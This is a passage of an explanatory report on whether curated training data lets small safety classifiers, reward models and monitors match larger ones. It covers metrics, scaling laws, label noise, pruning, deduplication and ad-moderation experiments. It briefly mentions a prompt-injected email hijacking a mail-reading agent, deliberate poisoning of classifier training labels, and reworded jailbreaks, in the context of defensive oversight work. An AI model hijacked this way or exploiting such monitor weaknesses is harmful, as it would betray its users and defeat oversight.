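# Data Curation versus Model Scale in Safety Classifiers and Reward Models

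## What safety classifiers, reward models and monitors do, and what it means for curation to beat scale

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use other machine-learning models to check them. Some flag harmful requests and answers, some score a chatbot's answers during its training, and others monitor the chatbot after its public release. All of them are overseers, meaning models that evaluate another model's behaviour.

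A model that oversees a popular chatbot has to check an enormous number of messages, and a larger overseer costs more to run on each one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' safeguards, notes that a smaller monitoring model costs less but may be less accurate. Several research groups have proposed that a small overseer will match one many times its size if its training data is chosen and labeled carefully enough. This idea is usually shortened to "curation beats scale", which can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

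### Three kinds of overseer

A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. For example, Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how engineers at Google give a language model a definition of clickbait and then ask of each advertisement, "Is this ad clickbait?"

A guard model is a safety classifier that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs, made by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on labelled examples). *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, in which the guard model judges whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, in which it judges whether the answer is unsafe given the request. The verdicts can differ, since a refusal is a harmless answer to a harmful request. Most guard models produce a verdict the way a chatbot produces its next word, by assigning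 probabilities to possible continuations. The verdict therefore comes with a score, and the developer sets the threshold for acting on it.

A reward model gives a chatbot's answer a numerical score. It learns to do this from human comparisons, such as those ChatGPT collects when it shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), someone writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer tells them to practise the slides and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through followed by rest. If a labeller picks the warmer answer, the prompt, the two answers and the choice together form a preference pair. A reward model trained on many thousands of these pairs gives higher scores to the sort of answer people pick, and developers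 use those scores to train the chatbot or to select among its answers.

A monitor checks a deployed model for signs of harm. For example, an AI assistant with access to someone's mailbox might open an email in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward the owner's bank statements, and start to comply. A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can stop the forwarding. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) lists the inputs that existing monitors use: actions, calls to software tools, outputs, written-out reasoning, and the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe is a very small classifier, often linear, that works on those activations. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a linear probe scores every exchange while Anthropic's Claude is still writing, and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to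 a second classifier for closer examination.

The kinds overlap. A guard model on live traffic is also a monitor, and a probe can do the work of a safety classifier.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair records only which answer won. To get from wins to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B as

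$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Say the warm answer scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 labellers in 100 would choose the warm answer.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. The penalty is −ln 0.82, about 0.2, if the labeller chose the warm answer, and −ln 0.18, about 1.7, if the labeller chose the blunt one. When the model is confidently right about a pair, a wrong label therefore changes the scores much more than a correct one would, which is one reason label accuracy matters.

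The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. Because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt, training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure. The treatise also points out that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions the model can learn. If every rejected answer is rude, a reward model can do well in training just by telling rude answers from polite ones.

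### How to measure an overseer

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful. A classifier flags 120 messages, and 80 of those are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.73 here. F1 is low if either P or R is low.

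All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier raises a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare two classifiers fairly, researchers often fix the false-positive rate, typically at 1%, and compare recall at that rate. Many papers instead report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC averages over every threshold, including those no operator could use in practice. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out that recall at a 1% false-positive rate can matter more where monitoring is costly.

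A threshold chosen to give a fixed flag rate guarantees that rate only on the traffic used to set it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold at the score that flags 1% of a pool of ordinary chats. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool of chats from another collection.

Whether a 1% false-positive rate is strict depends on how rare the harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At that rate, a million messages would include 100 that show such signs and 999,900 that do not. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 90 messages and wrongly flag 9,999, so a reviewer would read about 111 false positives for every correct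 flag.

Better recall hardly helps. Even a classifier that missed nothing would have a precision of 1%. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out, shows why:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{recall}}{p \cdot \text{recall} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where p is the share of harmful items and FPR the false-positive rate. With p at one in 10,000, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. For half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000. Accuracy, the plain share of correct verdicts, is useless in this regime: a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

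With a second check, the first stage can raise more false alarms without users noticing, because the second stage can clear them. In the two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe flagged 5% of production traffic, but the system refused only 0.05%. Precision also depends on which harmless items are in the test set, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without a description of them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector's precision fell to a third when all the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks.

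Precision and recall also presuppose that somebody knows the right answer. For advertising policy, as Krause and Chang observe, even the experts disagree, so they measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose an expert and a model each label 50 of 1,000 ads as clickbait, and 25 of those ads are the same. They agree on 950 ads, or 95%. But two labellers who each picked 5% of the ads at random would agree on 90.5% of them, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.47. Krause and Chang cite conventions by which a kappa above 0.4 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is exceptionally good.

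Reward models need their own measures. The most common is accuracy on pairs held back from training, which is how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Best-of-N selection is closer to actual use. The chatbot writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, with no change to the chatbot itself. Researchers then judge the reward model by the quality of the answers it selects. This is a harder test than pairwise accuracy because one bad answer with a mistakenly high score is enough to spoil the choice, and a larger N makes such an answer more likely.

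### Parameters, examples and the quality of examples

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or the number of training examples. Adding parameters increases the computation needed for every message the overseer processes, while adding training examples requires labelling time and computation once. From here on, "scale" means the number of parameters. Data quality is a separate matter and has several parts. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) treats the size of a preference dataset, the share of wrong labels in it and the amount of information in each pair as separate properties, and a dataset can be good in one and poor in another.

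Outside controlled experiments, the three quantities rarely vary one at a time. Shen and colleagues found that the top reward models on a standard leaderboard ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, and their training sets from 10,000 examples to more than 700,000. A ranking of such models cannot show which of these differences made one model perform better than another.

The number of examples covers only the last stage of training. A guard model fine-tuned on 500 ads has already learned English from an enormous body of text. The size of a probe is also misleading, because a probe with a few thousand parameters takes its input from a model that may have hundreds of billions.

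Curation is work on the third quantity. The main operations are these:

- Selection: choosing from a large stock the examples worth training on.
- Relabelling: replacing doubtful labels with those of better-informed labellers.
- Filtering: discarding examples that fail a fixed rule, such as pairs on which the labellers disagreed.
- Pruning: removing examples judged to add little or to do harm.
- Deduplication: removing exact or near copies.
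- Active learning: letting the current model pick the examples that people should label next.

In practice, developers combine these operations. In Krause and Chang's procedure, an untuned language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. The engineers group the ads under each label separately and look for groups that overlap, since overlap suggests that the model doesn't reliably distinguish the two categories. They send neighbouring ads with opposite labels from these groups to human experts, use some of the experts' labels to test the model and the rest to fine-tune it, then repeat the cycle. Because this changes which ads the model learns from, who labels them and what share of them are clickbait, measuring the gain from the whole procedure does not show which operation produced it.

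Having a large model write or label the examples is a form of distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". A small overseer trained this way gets part of its skill from the larger model's parameters.

### Four claims

The statement that curation beats scale can mean any of the following:

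1. On the same model, a few curated examples do as well as many uncurated ones.
2. A small model with curated data does as well as a larger model with ordinary data.
3. When the data are equally good, a larger model does little better than a small one.
4. An overseer need not grow when the model it oversees grows.

An invented example shows how the first three differ. The numbers are F1 scores for a small and a large classifier, each trained once on a big ordinary dataset and once on a small curated one.

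| | 100,000 ordinary examples | 500 curated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Large model | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Claim 1 compares results within a row, and it holds in both rows. It concerns the cost of labelling, not how many parameters the classifier needs. Curation can bring a small model to its own best performance without bringing it to a larger model's best, so claim 1 can hold when claim 2 fails. For example, if the small model reached only 0.80 with curated data, 500 examples would still have replaced 100,000, but the large model with its ordinary data would be ahead at 0.84.

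Claim 2 also holds in this table, by 0.86 to 0.84. That comparison runs along the diagonal, as do many of the striking ones in the literature, where some small reward models do beat 70-billion-parameter ones. Claim 3 is a comparison down a column, and it is false in this table because the large model reaches 0.91 when trained on the same 500 curated examples. Claim 2 may be enough for a developer who can't afford to run the large model. A developer who can afford it, and wants to know whether the money would be wasted, needs to know whether claim 3 is true, which can't be established by showing that a small model beats a badly trained large one.

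A poorly chosen test set can also make Claim 3 look true when it is false. If a tenth of the labels in the test set are wrong, two very good classifiers will both score about 90% accuracy and look equally good. If the test set is half harmful and half harmless, two models with equal F1 scores may still flag harmless text at very different rates. Where only one message in 10,000 is harmful, the rate of false flags determines whether a model is usable.

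Claims 1 to 3 compare overseers on a fixed task, while claim 4 concerns a task that changes as the overseen model becomes more capable. A stronger model writes longer programs with subtler faults and carries out plans in which each step looks innocent. A small overseer might match a large one at judging the answers of today's chatbots but fall behind at judging those of their successors. Some parts of the job probably change less than others. A user's request for a nerve agent recipe reads the same whichever model receives it, so claim 4 is more plausible for prompt moderation than for judging a week of a model's unsupervised work. The Frontier Model Forum, discussing the use of AI to evaluate AI, mentions the principle that evaluating work is typically easier than producing it. That principle would also support claim 4, but how far it holds is an empirical question.

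A developer might keep an overseer at the same size for years and still have to collect and label new data with each release of the model it oversees. According to Lambert, a common working assumption is that preference data work best when they come from the model being trained or a close relative, because each model family has its own writing style. Probes depend even more on the specific model they monitor and generally need retraining for every new version.

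## Theory: what better data can and cannot replace

### The additive scaling law

When researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, the error usually falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known version to the results of more than 400 language models:

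$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training examples or, for a language model, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. A/N^a is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by having too little data.

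Curation makes each example more informative, which shrinks the data term just as raising D would. It can also lower E if wrong labels account for part of it. Curation does not change N, so under this law it leaves the parameter term unchanged.

How much this matters depends on which term is larger. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, where the error is the average penalty for predicting the next token. The table applies them to two models, assuming that curation makes every token worth four ordinary ones.

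| | 5 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, ordinary data | 2.83 | 2.28 |
| 1 billion parameters, curated data | 2.58 | 2.20 |
| 10 billion parameters, ordinary data | 2.64 | 2.08 |
| 10 billion parameters, curated data | 2.39 | 2.01 |

With 5 billion tokens, the small model with curated data beats the large one with ordinary data. The data term is 0.79 before curation, while the small model's parameter term is 0.35. With 400 billion tokens, the data term falls to 0.23 and the large model wins. The small model would match it only if curation made each token worth more than 500 ordinary ones. In both columns the large model with curated data does best, so claim 3 fails even where claim 2 holds.

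These figures are only an illustration. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that rounding in the published constants biases the law's predictions. The law's additive form is also an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) fits a law in which model size and data interact, and this law predicts held-out results better in most of the paper's tests. If the two interact, better data could change how much a larger model helps. The additive law also describes models that learn next-token prediction from scratch, whereas a guard model starts from a pre-trained language model, so its recall may not follow the same curve.

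Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tested which part of the scaling law data quality affects. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the training samples for a translation model and a language model, at three dataset sizes each. Changing only the law's data term was enough to fit the damage. By their fitted constants, corrupting half the samples harmed the language model about as much as removing half of them, and the translation model about as much as removing 38%. But they used only one model size for each task, so the experiment could not show whether bad data changes the benefit of a larger model. They also corrupted samples by scrambling or blanking out words at random, which is milder than labeling a harmful message "harmless".

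### The cost of random label errors

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate R, and a random fraction p of the labels is wrong. The classifier disagrees with a label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − p)R, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, with probability p(1 − R). Adding the two gives

$$\text{measured error} = p + (1 - 2p)R.$$

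*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this formula to show that random label errors preserve the ranking of classifiers as long as p is below one half. Take two classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10%. If 20% of the labels are wrong, their measured error rates are 23% and 26%. The better classifier still has the lower rate, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the measured rates are 41% and 42%, a gap of 1 point.

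Training has to find the better rule despite chance variation in the sample, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. When the gap between the rules is (1 − 2p) times as wide, training therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples. That is 1.2 times as many at p = 0.05, 2.8 times at p = 0.2 and 25 times at p = 0.4. For example, 10,000 labels with a 20% error rate are as useful as about 3,600 clean ones.

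Random errors in the training labels affect D, but enough data makes up for them. They raise E only when the test labels also contain them, because even a perfect classifier then has a measured error of p.

Relabelling a dataset by having several people label each item and taking the majority vote doesn't always take less labour than collecting more noisy examples. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) finds that the number of labels needed grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2p)² either way, where p is the labellers' error rate, with a slightly worse remainder for majority voting. More accurate labellers do reduce the number of labels needed. A label from an expert who errs 5% of the time is worth 2.25 labels from people who err 20% of the time, so using the expert saves money if each expert label costs less than 2.25 times as much.

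The calculation assumes that total error is what matters, which is rarely true for a safety classifier. If a training set has 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, 4,950 harmless messages end up labeled "harmful", along with 950 that really are harmful. This means 84% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, even though 95% of all labels are correct.

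### Errors that more data cannot average out

Random errors cancel out because, for any kind of message, most labels are still right. Diochnos's guarantees also cover error rates that vary from one message to another, as long as the rate stays below one half for every message. Systematic errors break that condition. If labellers don't know a slang term for a drug, they may mark nearly every offer to sell it as harmless. A model trained on such labels learns to classify the offers as harmless, whether it sees a thousand of them or a million. If the offers make up 3% of the messages, the classifier's error rate can't fall below about 3% unless it departs from its training labels. Curation can remove this part of E by finding the group and having someone better informed relabel it. Using a larger model doesn't correct the labels and may reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

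Deliberate corruption is worse still. Diochnos presents a proof, originally by Kearns and Li, about an adversary who gets random chances to replace a training example and its label. For example, one kind of message might make up 5% of traffic. If the adversary replaces 4.8% of all examples with mislabeled messages of this kind, the dataset contains as many wrong labels for them as right ones. No algorithm can tell from the data which labels are right, so none can guarantee an error rate below 5%, however large the dataset. A developer who trains a classifier on reports from users, some of whom want it to fail, faces a version of this problem.

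### Which examples to keep

Even when labels are equally accurate, some examples improve a model more than others. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed data pruning in a simple mathematical setting. A "teacher" model labels random points by which side of a straight boundary they fall on, and a "student" model of the same form is trained to recover the boundary from those labels. Points closer to the boundary are harder examples.

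With a random sample, the student's error falls slowly, because most new points lie in regions the student already classifies correctly. In practice, cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. If data are plentiful, keeping only the hard examples works much better, since they show exactly where the boundary runs. In theory, the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided that the developer prunes more strictly as the original pool grows. If data are scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, because the student doesn't yet have even a rough estimate of the boundary. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

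All this depends on knowing which examples are hard. In the model, the pruner estimates difficulty from its own boundary. If that boundary is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, the researchers could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, even with the best difficulty measures. More could be discarded when fine-tuning pre-trained models, one of which matched its full CIFAR-10 performance with a tenth of the data. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by a difficulty score generally can't beat the ordinary scaling law when it keeps 30% of the data or less. Krause and Chang's work on ads kept far less than that, cutting 100,000 examples to a few hundred, but their procedure also adds new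 expert labels, which this theory doesn't cover.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extended the analysis to labellers who make mistakes. It compared small and large datasets, each with a strong or a weak labeller. Keeping only the hard examples was best when the dataset was large and the labeller strong. In the other three cases, keeping everything was best. If a developer has to prune anyway and the labeller is weak, keeping the easy examples is better in theory, as long as the pruner is good. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, a model trained on part of the data supplied the labels and chose which examples to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model was trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million.

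The same paper collects results from mathematical reasoning. Training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 56.7% on a set of competition problems, compared with 50.2% for 114,000 examples. On the hardest problems, training on 1,000 examples gave 28.4%, while a million gave 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's starting ability, since it had already mastered most of the ordinary problems but not the hardest. If safety classifiers behave the same way, a small curated set could raise their average score without improving their detection of unusual attacks.

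Three assumptions limit what pruning theory can tell a developer of overseers:

- In both analyses the student has the same form as the true rule, so it is always large enough to learn it. There is no parameter term. The results therefore bear on claim 1, about few examples against many, and cannot show that curation replaces size.
- The inputs are symmetric, which makes the two classes equally common. Harm is rare. Sorscher and colleagues found that every difficulty measure they tried on ImageNet made imbalances between classes worse, and they had to rebalance the data to maintain accuracy.
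- "Hard" has to mean close to the boundary. Many practical scores instead measure how badly a trial model misses the recorded label, and an obvious threat with the label "harmless" then counts as very hard. If 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, the hardest 1,000 examples could include all 500 mistakes.

The form of the label also matters. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) compared two image subsets of very different quality. They gave nearly identical results when a teacher model supplied a probability for every class, but quality made a difference when each image had a single fixed label.

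The right amount of pruning also depends on how long training lasts. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter that keeps the best 10% raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool worked better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, and each repeat helped less than the one before. After about four passes, the best tenth of the data was less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. Under their fitted scaling law, the best choice is to keep the top 10% for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

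Guard models are usually fine-tuned only briefly, which favours strict filtering. But the thresholds come from image–caption training, in which the model compares each pair with many others, so they don't carry over to text classifiers. A developer would have to measure them again for a text classifier.

### Preference pairs with large and small differences

For reward models, the counterpart of difficulty is the gap between the two answers' scores. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that most datasets record a single vote per pair. Even if only 55 labellers in 100 would pick answer A, a single vote records a complete win for one side. Estimating the true split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take up to 97 votes per pair.

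They compare the training penalty based on one vote with the penalty based on the true split. Let w be the share of labellers who would choose the winning answer and d the gap in scores. Their formula for the average squared difference between the two penalties is

$$\big[\text{Var}(w) + (1 - \text{mean}(w))^2\big] \times \text{mean}(d^2).$$

The first factor is small when the preferences are strong (w close to 1) and consistent (little variation in w), so they recommend keeping pairs with large and similar gaps. But the derivation multiplies two averages as if they were independent, although both depend on the gap d, and the second factor grows as d increases. For a single pair, the squared difference is (1 − w)²d². Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is zero when the answers tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then declines. The mathematics therefore supports dropping pairs with middling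 gaps, but not nearly tied pairs.

The better argument for the filter is experimental. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on all the data, used it to measure the gap in reward between the two answers in each pair, and had GPT-4 rejudge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and for fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Retraining the reward model on the 40% to 60% of pairs with the largest gaps gave the best chatbots for all three base models. With Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's answers beat the human-preferred reference answers 90% of the time, up from 80% with the full dataset. The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed.

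Other papers have reached the opposite conclusion, including *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which favours pairs with small gaps. To resolve this disagreement, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed access to a perfect reward model, so that errors in measuring the gap could not affect the comparison. Easy pairs with large gaps consistently did better, particularly for smaller base models.

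In safety data, though, the reward model may need to learn from pairs with a small gap, such as two answers about a chemical that differ only in one dangerous detail. The filter also relies on the first reward model's scores, so where that model is confidently wrong about a whole class of answers, the gaps are large and the bad pairs stay in.

### Near-duplicates and how to remove them

Safety datasets contain many near-copies, because people share jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards) and change a few words. Copies make a dataset look larger than it is. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this: n examples in groups of m are worth about

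$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r},$$

where r, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the examples within a group resemble one another. If 10,000 prompts consist of 500 templates with 20 rewordings each, and r is 0.5, they are worth about 950 independent prompts. At r = 1 they are worth 500. Exact repetition during training has a similar limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a scaling law that replaces D with an "effective" amount of data, which has a ceiling however many times the model goes over the same text.

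A program can find exact copies by comparing characters, but it needs embeddings to find rewordings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program embeds every example and measures the similarity of each pair, usually by the angle between the two lists. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it discards one of the two examples. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, so developers often sort them into clusters first and compare only within each cluster. With 1,000 equal clusters, about 500 million comparisons remain.

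Removing near-duplicates also requires choosing which copy to keep. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes a Google algorithm that repeatedly picks the most useful remaining example and rules out everything within a set distance of it. The algorithm does this for many distances and keeps the subset that scores highest on a formula combining usefulness and variety. That score is guaranteed to be at least half the best possible score, but the guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of a classifier trained on the subset.

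Two prompts can have similar meanings but need different labels. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" may be close together in embedding space, and a classifier needs both in its training data. Krause and Chang send such pairs to experts, but a deduplication program that ignores labels could delete one of them.

Removing repeats also changes how common each kind of message appears. Suppose one sentence occurs 1,000 times in a chatbot's traffic, and the surrounding conversation makes it harmful in 100 cases. If deduplication leaves one harmful and one harmless copy, the sentence looks harmful half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The overall rate of harm in a dataset can be distorted in the same way. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages but used where one message in 10,000 is harmful, its probabilities will be far too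 high. When it gives a message a 99% probability of harm, that means odds of 99 to 1 at the training data's rate of harm. Multiplying by the true odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 101, or a probability of about 1%.

A developer who knows the true rate can correct for this with the same multiplication, but only if the mix of messages within each class is unchanged. Deduplication also changes that mix, because it gives a scam that thousands of people received the same weight as one that appeared only once. Storing the number of copies and using it as a weight in training preserves the frequencies, but it lets the most common templates dominate again. Alternatively, the developer can train on the deduplicated data and set the threshold on a separate sample of ordinary traffic with its repeats left in.

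## Experiments that change the training data of harm classifiers

Several groups have tested claim 1 directly by training the same harm classifier on different data and comparing the results. Google's study of advertisements used classifiers of two sizes, so it is also relevant to claims 2 and 3.

### Finding rare harm in live traffic

Harmful messages are hard to collect because they are rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled when building the classifier behind its Moderation service involved self-harm. A labeller reading prompts at random would find about one such prompt in every 2,500.

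OpenAI used active learning to choose which messages people would label. In each round, the current classifier scored a large random sample of traffic. OpenAI then picked some messages at random, some with high scores for at least one kind of harm, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. Both methods started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 labels in each of three rounds, from a pool of 500,000 messages. About 40% of the actively chosen messages were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively chosen messages and 0.03% of the random ones. At those rates, collecting 1,000 hateful threats would take about 150,000 labels with active learning and 3.3 million with random selection. The classifier trained with active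 learning improved more in every category, by up to ten times in the rare ones.

This is good evidence for claim 1, since both versions used the same model and the same number of labels. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more harmful examples and how much from having harder ones.

Adding data could also make the classifier worse. The researchers had GPT-3 write twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and mixing these into the training data hurt performance. They assumed that each text matched its prompt, so a text written in response to a request for hateful content got the label "hateful" without anyone checking it. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but many of them started with only a handful of labels.

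### The Google Ads experiment

In Krause and Chang's August 2025 study, a few hundred expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. The study used the loop outlined earlier. Clustering finds pairs of neighbouring ads that the model labels differently, experts decide the right labels, and engineers fine-tune the model on some of those labels and test it on the rest. Clickbait ads make up less than 1% of live traffic, and the untuned model, prompted with few or no examples, misses many of them. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, those that cover more of the range of ads get priority. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

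Krause and Chang tried this with two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task. They also trained each model on crowdsourced labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the model and the experts.

| | Easier task, crowd labels | Easier task, curated labels | Harder task, crowd labels | Harder task, curated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 100,000 | about 450 | about 100,000 | about 250 |
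| 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Claim 1 holds in all four comparisons. The larger model did much better with curated labels, while the smaller one only matched its earlier quality, using a tiny fraction of the data.

Claim 2 fails on both tasks. The larger model with crowd labels scored 0.36 and 0.23, while the smaller model with curated labels scored 0.25 and 0.13. Claim 3 fails by a wider margin. The larger model's lead grew from 0.12 and 0.10 with crowd labels to 0.31 and 0.25 with curated labels, so curation made model size matter more. Perhaps the smaller model could not represent the distinctions the experts drew, so better labels barely helped it. If this pattern is general, a developer who improves the labels has more reason to try a larger classifier.

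None of the models came close to the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. These experiments cut the training data from 100,000 examples to 450 or 250, a reduction of about 220 or 400 times. The 10,000-fold reduction in the study's title refers to production systems that use bigger models. Krause and Chang say that quality in those systems held steady or improved, but they give no scores.

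The comparison between crowd and curated labels also has several confounds:

- About 40% of the curated examples were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced ones. A model trained on the crowd labels learns that clickbait is rare and will tend to flag too few ads on a test set where it is common. Lowering its threshold might have closed part of the gap. When positives are this rare, even a small rate of random label errors can also make many of the "clickbait" labels wrong.
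- The test ads came from the same loop as the curated training ads, so they were mostly borderline cases. This favours models trained on borderline cases. It also leaves open how often the curated models would flag ordinary ads, which make up nearly all the traffic.
- The test sets were small. With 150 test ads, of which the model and the experts each flag about 40%, a kappa of 0.38 has a 95% range of roughly 0.23 to 0.53. The crowd-trained model's score on the harder task, 0.23, is at the edge of that range. The gain on the easier task, which had about 250 test ads, is more secure.
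- Two models from one family can't show how the effect changes with size.

It is also unclear how much of curation's benefit came from better labels and how much from the choice of ads. On the ads the loop selected, the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say curated labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced ones reliably. Their own experts fell just short of that on the harder task, where curation still helped the larger model, so 0.8 is better treated as a rule of thumb than a cutoff. They could have separated the effect of label quality from that of ad selection by having experts label 450 randomly chosen ads, or by training a model on crowd labels for the 450 selected ones, but they report neither test.

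Google's advertising business also uses clustering to reduce the number of ads a large language model has to review. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that filters ads, removes duplicates and clusters the rest. The model reviews one ad from each cluster, and the system applies the verdict to the whole cluster. This cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000, with twice the recall of an earlier model that wasn't a language model. The result shows that clustering can reduce the cost of running a large overseer, but it isn't evidence about curating training data, because the system reduces the number of ads reviewed rather than the number of training examples.

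### How much the choice of examples matters

Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, kept the labelling effort equal and changed only how they chose examples. They collected Reddit posts about self-harm, emergencies, and medical, legal and financial problems. Each method picked 100 posts for people to label, and the researchers added these to the same 150 posts. One method picked posts at random. Another clustered the posts and picked the one in each cluster for which the current model's prediction was least certain. They then trained five small language models on each resulting set.

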